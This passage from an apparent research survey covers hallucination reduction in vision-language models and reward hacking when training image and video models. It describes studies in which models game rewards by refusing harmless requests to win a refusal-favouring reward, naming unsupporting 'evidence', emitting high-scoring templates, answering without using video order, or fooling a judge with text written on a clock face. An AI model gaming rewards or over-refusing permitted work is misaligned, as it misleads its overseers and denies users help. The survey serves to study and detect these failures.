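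In a human evaluation with 146 questions, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the paper's headline relative reduction of 34.8%. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Feedback accounts for only about half of this larger drop, because supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers to short questions had already reduced the share to 65.1%. That fine-tuning didn't reduce object hallucinations, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since standard DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5% for any hallucination and the same 21.9% for objects.

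Corrections also required less data than rankings. With 200 corrected answers, the hallucination rate was about as low as with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. But writing a correction probably takes longer than ranking answers, and Yu's team doesn't report the annotation time.

### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V (2024) replaces the human annotators with another VLM. According to *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the method splits each answer into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. A VLM, which can be a larger one such as LLaVA-NeXT-34B, answers the questions from the picture. The method combines the results into a score for the whole answer, then uses DPO to train on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers.

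Suppose a picture shows a cat and a grey sofa, and the model writes "The room has a cat, a red sofa and a lamp". The checker answers three questions:

- Is there a cat? Yes.
- Is the sofa red? No.
- Is there a lamp? No.

If the score is minus the number of rejected claims, this caption gets −2. Another caption, "The room has a cat, a grey sofa and a lamp", gets −1, so DPO trains the model to prefer it. The pair teaches the model about the sofa but not about the lamp, which appears in both captions. A third caption that mentions only the cat would get 0 and beat both, although it is the least informative.

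Dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims would treat long answers more fairly, but a model could then lower the ratio by adding safe claims, such as that the room has a floor. Han and colleagues tried both rules in their method and found that simply counting rejected claims reduced hallucination more.

Their method has the VLM check itself. This can work because a VLM often invents an object in a long description and then correctly denies that it exists when asked directly. The researchers checked 100 such answers by hand for LLaVA-1.5. Its "no" answers were right 94% of the time about whether an object existed, 80% about attributes such as colour and 77% about relations between objects. Its "yes" answers about existence were right 97% of the time. At these rates, all three verdicts on the caption about the red sofa would be right about 73% of the time, if the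 errors are independent.

For each picture or question, the VLM writes three answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the ones with fewer self-contradictions. No stronger model judges the answers, although GPT-4 extracts the claims about attributes and relations.

With self-checking, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3% on AMBER, an image hallucination benchmark, compared with 16.4% for RLAIF-V. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model from 2025, the share fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%. Self-checking may help less when a model repeats its remaining errors even if asked about them directly.

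Some of LLaVA-1.5's improvement also seems to come from a general tendency to answer "no". Its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 91.7% on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about objects that are never in the picture. On questions about relations, where the right answer can be "yes", accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. The model caught more false relations but also denied more true ones. RLAIF-V's accuracy on relations was even lower, at 51.4%.

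### Fewer errors or fewer details?

A model can avoid hallucination by saying very little. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on their benchmark, so the table shows a measure of detail beside each measure of error. GPT-4 assigned the informativeness and detailed-description scores.

| Training | Error | Detail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | Hallucination score (higher is better): 1.8 → 2.1 | Detailed description: 74.6 → 79.0 | Sun and colleagues |
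| RLHF-V | Answers with any hallucination: 74.7% → 55.5% | Informativeness: 33.4 → 40.0; detailed description: 79.7 → 75.3 | Yu and colleagues |
| RLAIF-V on LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with a hallucination: 36.4% → 16.4% | Listed objects mentioned: 51.4% → 51.4% | Han and colleagues |
| Self-checking on LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with a hallucination: 36.4% → 10.3% | Listed objects mentioned: 51.4% → 50.2% | Han and colleagues |
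| Self-checking on LLaVA-NeXT | Captions with a hallucination: 49.5% → 32.4% | Listed objects mentioned: 63.1% → 59.7% | Han and colleagues |

Most of the drop in hallucination isn't explained by captions mentioning fewer objects. RLAIF-V more than halved the hallucination rate while its captions mentioned just as many of the objects known to be in the picture. LLaVA-NeXT lost more detail with self-checking, and RLHF-V's results are mixed.

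With RLHF-V, the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Dropping objects at random wouldn't lower this share, so the model must have become more selective. It may have left out the objects it was unsure of, which would be sensible but wouldn't mean it had become better at recognising objects. None of the object counts would show whether a model had stopped mentioning colours or positions.

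LRV, an earlier open model, shows what can happen when a model limits the length of its answers. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, an automatic check found nonexistent objects in 32.3% of LRV's descriptions, against 50.5% for Muffin. But LRV scored only 47.3 for detailed description, and people found a hallucination of some kind in 82.9% of its answers, the highest rate of any model tested.

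### Real videos and edited copies

Multiple-choice questions prevent a model from saying less, but it can often guess the answer from what usually happens. The VLMs in *VideoHallu* did this with the exploding watermelon. In *Taming Hallucinations*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training on pairs of videos. They edited real clips so that, for example, an object vanished halfway through, and then asked the same question about the original and edited versions. The right answers differ, so a model that ignores the video gets at least one wrong.

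The editing also solves a labelling problem. VLMs can't reliably label impossible events because they overlook them, but here what changed and when is already known from the edit. A VLM given this information can write the questions and correct answers. Other VLMs check whether the edits worked.

The resulting dataset, DualityVidQA, has 104,000 question-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning and 20,000 pairs of videos for reinforcement learning. Its test set has another 600 human-annotated pairs. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and a separate reward for using the required format.

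The training method, DNA-Train, adjusts a GRPO-style algorithm so that real and edited clips influence the model equally. If a model answers a question correctly in a fraction R of its attempts, the average size of the advantages is 2·√(R·(1 − R)). For example, if the model correctly answers a question about a real clip 90% of the time and one about the edited copy 50% of the time, the averages are 0.6 and 1. DNA-Train rescales both to 0.8.

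Huang and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly for both videos. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 52.8% to 76.8%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.3%. The gain is 24.0 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms, although the abstract describes it as a relative improvement of 24.0%. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.1% on the edited videos and from 91.7% to 95.8% on the real ones.

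Supervised fine-tuning brought the model to 58.7%, and reinforcement learning added 18.1 points, for a total of 76.8%. The rescaling mattered much less. Ordinary GRPO reached 74.6% without it, and the 2.2-point difference on 600 pairs could be chance.

Training on paired videos was essential. A model trained only on edited videos got 13.1% of the pairs right, far below its score before training, and one trained only on real videos got 29.0%. The model trained only on edited videos had probably learned to report something odd in every clip. Yet its score on EventHallusion, another hallucination benchmark, rose from 33.5% to 57.5%, compared with 49.0% for the model trained on paired videos, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

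The test clips came from the same editing process as the training clips, so the model may partly have learned to recognise traces of editing. But the complete method also raised the EventHallusion score to 61.3% and slightly improved scores on four tests of general video understanding. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL gained less, with increases of 9.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 10.5 for the 72-billion one. These models were trained with far fewer steps of reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much larger models could benefit.

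### Three ways to earn an undeserved reward

Answer keys and automatic checks still leave room for reward hacking. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, provoked it deliberately in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the tests used questions about images where the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They found three kinds of hacking:

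- In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because the reward favours refusal. This is the extreme case of avoiding errors by saying less.
- In evidence hacking, the model names things that are supposedly visible to collect a bonus for visual evidence, whether or not they support its answer.
- In reward-form hacking, the model gives the same high-scoring template whatever the picture shows.

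The researchers compared three rewards. The simplest scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. An improved version also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added a keyword check for visual evidence. The table shows the share of outputs that a much larger VLM classified as reward hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
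| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models and answer keywords both reduced hacking, but neither eliminated it. With the form-only reward, even the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse answer than before reinforcement learning 54.9% of the time. Answer keywords reduced this to 26.4%. Hacking was more common when it was unclear whether a request was risky.

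Checking for evidence by keyword made hacking slightly worse at every size. A keyword check can't tell whether a model recognized a lamp in the image or only wrote the word "lamp". When Yao and colleagues used a VLM to check the evidence in questions about charts, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the two checks were tested on different tasks, and the same VLM checked the charts during training and measured hacking afterwards. No human ratings confirm the results.

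The choice of algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of outputs were hacks, while with RLOO, 67% to 68% were. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The researchers think GRPO is more resistant because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens extreme rewards.

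### Answering without watching

Rewarding only the final answer can also make a video model pay less attention to the video, according to *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a GRPO-style method and tested it on 640 multiple-choice questions about the order or progress of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't using the order of events.

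The share of unchanged answers stayed between 75% and 78% for about 16 training steps, then jumped to about 91% over the next dozen. A second run with a different random seed showed the same pattern. Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. With a penalty of 1, the share eventually fell to 67%, and with a penalty of 2 it fell to 48%.

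The penalty's effect depended on when it started. Xu resumed training from three points in the unpenalised run and applied a penalty of 1 for 50 steps. Unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, and to between 74% and 78% when it started during the jump. When it started afterwards, they stayed between 78% and 88%.

Accuracy also fell, from 82% without a penalty to 61% and 55% with the two penalties. Xu argues that guessing had inflated the original accuracy, but the reward could also explain the drop. A correct answer in the right format earns 1, so a penalty of 1 reduces it to 0 if the answer doesn't change with shuffling. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model can therefore earn more by answering incorrectly when a single frame is enough to answer the question.

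"Not watching" is also too strong a description, because shuffling leaves every frame intact, and a model that studies each frame but ignores their order would give the same answers. Even before the jump, about three quarters of the answers didn't depend on the order. The paired videos in DualityVidQA avoid this problem because the edit changes the correct answer, and the model has to get both versions right.

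### Why descriptions are easier to check

A judge can compare a description with its picture, but a generated clip has no original to compare it with. Text also divides easily into claims, so an annotator can change "red" to "grey" and get two answers that differ only in the error. An annotator correcting a generated clip in which a hand passes through a cup would have to redraw the hand in many frames to make an equally close pair. Huang and colleagues instead add a known fault to a real clip, but this method covers only the kinds of fault that the editing tools can produce.

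Developers can apply part of this approach to video generation by splitting the prompt into claims and checking each one against the generated video, as VeriPhy does. But those claims cover only what the prompt mentions, not details the video adds. In a written description, every added detail is itself a claim that can be checked.

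## What happens when a fixed reward model is optimised for too long

A reward model learns from a limited set of clips, and training can push a generator to produce clips unlike any of them. Generators have produced vanishing objects, darkened frames and confident but wrong paths through mazes while a reward was rising. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a generator goes wrong when its reward model stays fixed.

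They used reward gradients to train the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan 2.1. Their reward model scores half-finished clips in the generator's compressed internal format, which saves the computation needed to turn them into pixels. It was trained on pairs of clips with one marked as better, and it chose the better clip in 76.4% of new pairs. VideoReward did about as well on its own test, so this reward model was not unusually inaccurate.

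### High scores for unfamiliar clips

Without any constraint on the generator, the reward reached about 0.95 out of 1 within 20 updates. The clips began to blur around step 15, showed a grid-like pattern by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor by continuing ordinary training on real videos alongside training on the reward. The table shows how that run progressed. The motion column gives VBench's Dynamic Degree for 72 test clips.

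| Step | Reward | Score of generated clips | Score of real clips | Clips with motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.551 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.753 | 0.554 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.540 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

By step 1,000, the reward was at its highest and the number of moving clips had fallen from 49 to 20. Generated clips outscored real ones even before training, so the reward model was never reliable for comparing the two, and training doubled the gap.

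The reward model had learned to rank the clips in its training data. In its internal features, real clips lie roughly along a line from low scores to high ones. Optimising the generator against this model moved the generated clips past the high end of that line, where the model had no examples and gave nearly everything a high score, so its scores were unreliable. In one run, real and generated clips had separated so far that only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The generated clips had also become more alike.

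A more accurate reward model delays the failure. Su and colleagues built reward models from different layers of the generator and counted the updates before fewer than 30% of clips showed motion. The most accurate model lasted 850 updates, while one with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290.

The loss of motion in the table is only one possible outcome of their anchored runs. In another run with a fixed reward, 68.1% of clips still moved at step 500, but image quality had dropped to 60.0. They also show an anchored run in which the reward had no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates.

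### Why a nearly still clip scores well

VBench measures subject consistency by comparing the subject's appearance from frame to frame, so the frames match almost perfectly when nothing moves. In Su and colleagues' tests, still clips scored about 0.98, while moving clips from the original model scored about 0.95.

Those two figures are enough to explain the rise in the table's last column. If 29 of 72 clips stop moving and each gains 0.03, the average rises by 0.012, which equals the reported rise of 1.2 points on the table's scale. Consistency could therefore have improved this much without any moving clip getting better. Still clips also score well on smoothness, because it penalises abrupt changes between frames and they have none.

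Stillness also prevents many visible hallucinations, such as a cup jumping into a hand or a ball falling too slowly. A reward model trained on preferences may therefore have learned that clips with little motion tend to have fewer faults. But a motionless horse contradicts a prompt that asks for a galloping one.

Training can reduce motion even without a reward. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which animates still images, on about 4,000 real clips. The share of generated clips with substantial motion fell from 67% to 33%. Fréchet video distance nevertheless improved from 396 to 323, because it mostly reflects how individual frames look.

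The anchor in *CORE* is the same kind of training on real clips, so it may have caused part of the lost motion. A run with the anchor alone would have settled this, but Su and colleagues don't report one. Training with the anchor doesn't always lose motion, though, since their own method includes it and keeps the clips moving.

### Letting the reward model keep learning

Their method, CORE, updates the reward model throughout training. Before each update to the generator, the reward model takes ten training steps on fresh clips from it. Each step compares a generated clip with two clips from an existing preference dataset, one preferred and one rejected, which the researchers treat as real video. With s for the raw score, the reward model minimises

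log(1 + e^(s(generated) − s(preferred))) + 0.5 · log(1 + e^(s(rejected) − s(preferred)))

The left-hand term keeps the reward model's training examples up to date with the generator's output. On its own, this term could turn the reward model into a detector of generated video, which might rely on traces no viewer would notice. The right-hand term also trains the reward model to distinguish good clips from bad ones.

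Continuing to train the reward model isn't enough by itself. In an early version, training always pushed the generator towards a score of 0.9, although both real and generated clips scored only about 0.55. The share of clips with motion rose to about 90% at step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750.

CORE therefore uses a relative target, so a generated clip earns no extra reward for scoring higher than the real clip for the same prompt. Generated clips reached this limit in 44% of updates. Another term trains the model to make the generated clip's features more like those of the real clip. When training started from the same checkpoint, 56.9% of clips moved with the absolute target and 69.4% with the relative one. Adding the feature-matching term raised the share to between 82% and 85%.

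The full method raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92. On VBench-2.0, which tests faithfulness to the prompt and to physics, the total rose from 56.3 to 58.0, and the physics score rose by one point. Training took only about eight GPU-hours, though the model is small.

These gains are uncertain. In the main comparison, CORE averages 84.05 over six quality measures, against 81.38 for the original model. But the detailed results list two runs of the full method, which average 81.0 and 81.4, so neither shows an improvement. Both runs do keep the clips moving. Nobody collected human ratings. The tests also stop at step 600, before the point at which the early version was found to have collapsed, so they don't show whether CORE avoids collapse in much longer training.

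CORE also lowered subject consistency for moving clips from 0.95 to 0.90. Su and colleagues attribute this to larger movements, which is plausible, but the measure can't distinguish a horse turning its head from a horse changing into a different one. The reward model could miss such a change too, because it condenses a whole clip into one set of features.

### An opponent for the generator

SHIFT also updates its reward model during training, but that model scores only motion. One network examines how brightness moves between neighbouring frames, and another follows randomly chosen points through the whole clip. Both learn to tell real clips from generated ones, and the reward is higher when a clip's motion looks real. As the generator changes, both networks train on its latest clips. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a detector are trained against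 each other, except that no gradient passes from the detector to the generator.

The generator's loss combines its own clip x̃ with a real clip x:

A · ‖ε_θ(x̃) − ε̃‖² + ‖ε_θ(x) − ε‖²

Here A is the generated clip's advantage, which is its reward minus the batch average. Each squared difference is the ordinary denoising loss, and the right-hand one is the anchor to real data.

A fixed reward for short-term motion raised VBench's combined motion score from 85.9 to 91.0, but the appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and Fréchet video distance rose from 396 to 503. Ye and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

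The test of the adversarial updates compared two versions that both had the long-term motion reward and a further stabilising step. Updating the reward models raised the appearance score from 82.5 to 83.6 and lowered the distance from 460 to 402, but the motion score fell from 89.3 to 87.0. VBench's overall score stayed the same. The updates therefore prevented damage mainly by keeping the generator closer to its starting point.

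In the main comparison, SHIFT raised the overall score from 84.41 to 84.69. Flow-GRPO reached 84.63 but took 19.35 times as long per epoch as supervised fine-tuning, compared with 2.46 times for SHIFT. SHIFT's time saving over Flow-GRPO is much clearer than its gain in quality, which nobody checked with human raters. Since the reward covers only motion, a clip with one road worker instead of two could still receive the maximum reward.

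### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty is simpler because it doesn't change the reward model, but it slows training and requires a prediction from the starting model at every step.

The reweighting by exp(reward/β) applies to mistaken rewards as well as deserved ones. Suppose 1% of the starting model's clips are nearly still and the reward model overrates them by one point. Their share rises to about 7% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99% with β at 0.1. A stronger penalty (a larger β) limits the effect of the error, but it also limits the improvement in clips that deserve their reward.

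Evidence on the penalty for moving away from the starting model varies with the reward. In Flow-GRPO's image experiments, the penalty prevented most of the loss in picture quality, whereas DanceGRPO found that it made little difference. Su and colleagues argue that when the reward model scores half-finished clips, such restraints only postpone reward hacking. The penalty also can't correct a fault that the starting model already has, because repeating the fault doesn't move the generator away from that model.

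Ye and colleagues replace the starting model in the formula with the distribution of real videos. In principle, this gives weight to events that the generator never produced, such as fingers closing around a cup. This depends on the real clips showing the right motion and on training preserving it, which their own fine-tuning result gives reason to doubt.

### Comparing clips in pairs

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the generator learns mostly noise from the first group.

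A variant called Pref-GRPO, developed for images, has a judge compare the outputs in a group two at a time. Each output's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. This helps only if the judge is better at comparing outputs than at scoring them, since a judge that can't tell two clips apart will still pick winners at random.

For video, the evidence on that condition is mixed. Liu and colleagues' reward model was more accurate when trained on comparisons than on ratings. But in Furuta and colleagues' test, Gemini ranked real clips above generated ones much less reliably when it received both together than when it scored them separately.

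The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Eight clips need 28 comparisons, but only eight scores if each is rated separately. If all eight clips wrongly show a ball floating, one still ranks highest, and training makes that clip more likely.

### A clock that says 4:45

Reward hacking can happen without any training. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a high-scoring image during generation, without changing the generator. The method develops many candidates at once, uses the reward gradient to adjust them and keeps the best. The reward comes from a VLM that answers a yes-or-no question, and it rises as "yes" becomes more likely relative to "no".

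For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the VLM was asked whether the clock showed 4:45. It gave a high reward to an image from the search that had the hands in the wrong position but "4:45" written on the clock face.

Sabour and colleagues first tried a longer question that ruled out such tricks. This worked when there were only a few tricks to exclude, but when the question had four or more conditions, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre pictures.

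They then split the question into three, asking whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, the minute hand at 9 and the second hand at 12, and used the sum of the answers as the reward. They found this more reliable and used it to produce correct clocks, but they give no success rates for either fix. The split triples the number of VLM calls in a search that can already run the generator's network several thousand times for one picture. The reward also covers only what the questions mention, so a clock with correct hands, a fourth hand and "4:45" written across the face would pass all three.

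### Several questions, several judges

In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined split questions with two other defences. They trained language models to write programs that draw moving physical scenes, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. A VLM answers between 4 and 12 questions about each finished animation, and the reward is 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise.

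Requiring a yes to every question stops a model from scoring well by satisfying only the easy ones, but it also rejects some good animations. If a judge correctly answers yes 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect animation judged on eight questions passes only 66% of the time.

During training, three VLMs judged each animation by majority vote. In an earlier test, each judge agreed with people on about 84% of animations. If their errors were independent, the majority would agree with people about 93% of the time. If they all failed on the same animations, voting would add computation without improving accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the vote.

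For evaluation they used a fourth VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, that played no part in training. Its judgements matched people's on 87.8% of the animations in the earlier test, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Its errors included misjudging which object matched the description, how something moved and whether two objects touched, details that hallucinated video also often gets wrong.

After GRPO training without a KL penalty, people and this VLM agreed on 88.7% of animations from the 7-billion-parameter model and 86.9% of those from the 32-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues conclude that there was no clear reward hacking. For the smaller model, the agreement rate is weak evidence, because people rejected so many animations that a judge rejecting all of them would have agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

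More convincingly, people accepted 15.8% of the smaller model's outputs after GRPO, up from 6.1% after supervised fine-tuning. But the share of its programs that produced a playable video also rose, from 30.0% to 81.5%. People accepted about a fifth of the playable videos both before and after GRPO, so the entire gain may have come from more programs producing playable videos.

The larger model seems to have learned more about the scenes. On cases where every version produced a playable video, its acceptance rate rose from 24% after fine-tuning to 44% after GRPO. But those figures come from the evaluation VLM, and people checked the larger model only after GRPO.

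With these defences, a training step averaged 579 seconds, compared with 296 seconds when a language model judged the program without running it, and human evaluation took about 30 hours per model. The researchers didn't remove the vote or the split questions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A model that writes programs to draw simple shapes also has fewer ways to exploit a judge than a video generator does, because it can't easily blur a frame or add misleading textures.

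Using a separate judge for evaluation doesn't stop reward hacking, but it can reveal it if that judge has different weaknesses from the training judges. Here the weaknesses may be similar, because the evaluation judge, Qwen2.5-VL, is the predecessor of one of the three training judges. Even measurements that don't use a VLM can miss reward hacking, as Le and colleagues' accuracy measures did when falling objects vanished.

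## Errors that few raters can detect

A second judge can expose only the errors it recognises, and there are errors that almost everyone a developer might ask would miss. For example, most viewers have never seen a bird dance, a traditional dance of the Cahuilla people of southern California, so they can't tell whether a generated one is right.

### The wrong dance, performed well

The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a test that The Markup ran with another news outlet, CalMatters. The reporters gave nine prompts to four commercial generators: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3. Each generator made one clip per prompt, 36 in total. The prompts asked for a single person doing a particular dance, such as the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, a folklórico dance from Jalisco or an exercise from the Horton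 technique of modern dance.

One reviewer, with help from a second when needed, passed or failed each clip on six criteria: whether the person danced at all, did the requested dance, kept the same appearance, and moved as a human body can, and whether the setting and the camera matched the prompt. Dancers who knew the cultural dances judged those clips for accuracy. The reporters compared the pop dance clips with YouTube videos.

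The person danced in 35 of the 36 clips but never did the requested dance. Eleven clips had faults in movement or appearance, such as a head turning separately from its body, so at least 24 showed someone doing the wrong dance without any such fault. A choreographer called Veo's Horton clip "staggeringly lifelike", although it lacked the movement in the prompt. With no successes in only 36 clips, the true success rate could still be as high as 8%, or higher if success depends mostly on which dance is requested, since there were only nine dances.

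An ordinary rater could have caught some of these errors. One prompt described the sprinkler move as one hand behind the neck and the other sweeping in a wide arc, which anyone can check. But the prompt for the bird dance described only a woman in a ribbon skirt and "slow, majestic movement". A rater who doesn't know the dance can check only the skirt and the speed, and will pass any slow dance in a ribbon skirt. A VLM that can't recognize the dance can also check only those details.

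Existing automatic scores don't reliably catch these errors either. Rani (2026) points out in *CultureScore* that a reward model such as VideoScore measures only visual quality, so a clip with a handshake scores the same as one with the namaste that the prompt requested. The benchmark *HumanScore*, by Fang, Xiang and colleagues, checks for movements that violate human biomechanics, but a video of the wrong dance may not contain any.

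If raters compare two wrong dances, they will probably prefer the more fluent one, so training will make the generator's mistake more convincing. An expert would reject both, so there would be nothing to reinforce unless the expert gave partial credit for correct steps, as the maze reward does.

Even partial credit may not be enough. The Markup's reporters also tried prompts that described each dance step by step, and the clips were no more accurate. The generators' problem therefore seems to go beyond not knowing what the dance's name means. If they can't produce the movements, recordings of the dance would help more than any rater's judgment.

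### Knowing what should happen next

Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge many videos about science, charts or social customs. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 436 cases of this kind. Each case gives the generator a first frame and a prompt, and the generator has to show what happens next. One prompt puts a block of sodium into ethanol containing phenolphthalein, a chemical indicator. A rater who doesn't know what phenolphthalein does can't tell whether the liquid should change colour.

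The scoring has two stages. Each case comes with five to seven questions and their correct answers. In the first stage, a VLM answers the questions from what is visible in the clip, and a language model marks those answers against the key. The score is

A^0.8 · D^0.2

where A is the share of correct answers and D is the share on questions about the order of events and their causes. If A is 40% and D is also 40%, the score is 40. If D is only 20%, the score falls to about 35, so a generator loses a little for getting the objects right and the events wrong. In the second stage, a VLM rates each clip's reasoning, consistency over time and looks from 1 to 5, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%.

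The researchers compared five commercial and six open generators on 80 of the cases. The table averages the published scores within each group, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Area | Question score, commercial | Question score, open | Rating, commercial | Rating, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 42.5 | 17.1 | 69.4 | 36.3 |
| Human behaviour | 36.5 | 17.1 | 77.8 | 35.3 |
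| Logic, mathematics and experiments | 26.4 | 12.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 |
| Text, charts and diagrams | 36.9 | 21.1 | 47.8 | 23.5 |

Commercial generators scored about twice as high as open ones. Their overall question scores ranged from 32.4 to 39.8, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 the highest, while the open models scored from 14.4 to 17.9. No commercial model's confidence interval overlapped with an open model's. The open models were especially weak on the order of events. For five of them, only 6% to 9% of answers about this were correct, compared with 26% to 32% for the commercial models.

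Logic was the hardest area by every measure. Wu and colleagues rank text and charts as the second hardest. That ranking is consistent with the ratings but not with the question scores, because the open models did best on text and chart questions.

Kling's results for human behaviour show how a fluent clip can mislead. Kling had the highest rating of all eleven generators, 87.2, but the lowest question score of the five commercial ones, 32.5. The test included few cases of human behaviour, so the exact order is uncertain.

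Wu and colleagues also gave some generators prompts that described what should happen, which raised Sora 2's share of correct answers from 35% to 45%. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to predict the outcome, but it still got more than half the questions wrong when given the description.

The answer key also has errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and answers. Two people audited about 300 of them, rejected 7.8%, and corrected or removed those. The benchmark has well over 2,000 questions, so if the rest have the same error rate, 150 or more faulty ones probably remain.

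### When raters agree and are wrong

To test automatic judges, Wu and colleagues also built WorldRewardBench, a set of 5,969 human comparisons. The fifteen annotators were video generation researchers and users of such tools, and they had an hour of training. For each case they saw the first frame, the prompt and eight clips without the names of the generators, and rated each clip on the same three aspects as the VLM.

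At least two people rated every clip. If two ratings of one aspect differed by more than one point, or three ratings spanned more than two points, further annotators rated the clip until it had at least four ratings. Nobody chose directly between two clips. Instead, the researchers compared clips by their average ratings. They counted averages less than 0.1 apart as a tie and dropped most pairs in which one clip was far better.

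After the extra ratings, agreement was fairly good. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for reasoning and 0.65 for looks. But if two annotators both wrongly believe that the liquid with the sodium should stay clear, their ratings match and the mistake remains. These annotators were experts in generated video, not in chemistry or genetics, and one prompt involves reading a chart of gene activity.

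A VLM trained or tested on such labels inherits these gaps and has others of its own. The best judge picked the clip that people had rated higher in 74% of untied pairs, but in only 62% of those about text and charts.

The benchmark's question score ranked the generators almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.955, which Wu and colleagues treat as validation. However, the VLM's rating of appearance alone matched people's rankings even more closely, at 0.982, probably because the better generators are better at nearly everything. The question score's close match therefore doesn't show that the questions measure reasoning.

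### Where a long clip goes wrong

In a long video, raters may see that something is wrong without knowing where it began. Most generators make clips of about five seconds. To make a longer video, a program uses the last frame or frames of one clip as the start of the next, so a 50-second video is a chain of ten clips.

If each five-second part of a video has a 90% chance of being free of errors, a 50-second video has a 35% chance and a 250-second video has a 0.5% chance. A single score for the whole video also gives little information about which part to change. If the third of ten parts introduces an error, ordinary GRPO makes all ten less likely, including the two good parts before it and the seven after it that only continued from a bad frame.

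Judges that sample only a few frames can also miss errors in the movement between them. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a VLM compared clips using eight frames from each, whatever their length. It ranked Sora 2's 8-second and 12-second clips first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. The researchers think eight frames from a longer clip show more events, which looks like better reasoning, but leave out more of the movement between frames. In a 50-second video, eight frames would be more than six seconds apart.

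### Training on the model's own errors

One remedy for accumulating errors needs no outside judge. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025), by Li, Pan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, traces the problem to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the first frame always comes from a real video, but in a long chain it comes from the generator and already contains small errors. The generator has never learned to handle such a frame, so it adds larger errors and passes them on to the next part.

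Their method, error recycling, adds the generator's own errors to the training data. The generator makes a quick one-step estimate x̂ of a real clip x, and a program stores the difference, x̂ − x. It keeps up to 500 such errors for each of 50 noise levels. Later, it adds a stored error e to the first frame f of another real clip and trains the generator to produce that clip anyway. In the simplest case, the loss is

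‖v(x_t, f + e) − (x − n)‖²

Here n is the starting noise, x_t is the mixture of clip and noise, and v is the velocity that the network predicts. The difference on the right-hand side is the velocity that leads to the undamaged clip, so the generator learns to repair a flawed start instead of copying it. Some training inputs stay clean so that it keeps its ordinary skills. VideoAgent's refinement step also learns from the generator's own mistakes, using a recorded demonstration as the correct answer.

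The researchers fine-tuned Wan 2.1 on about 6,000 short clips. On 250-second videos of a single scene, subject consistency rose from 80.0 to 97.5 and image quality from 65.4 to 71.5. When the prompt changed as the story went on, consistency rose only from 67.9 to 70.9, but image quality improved by about 14 points.

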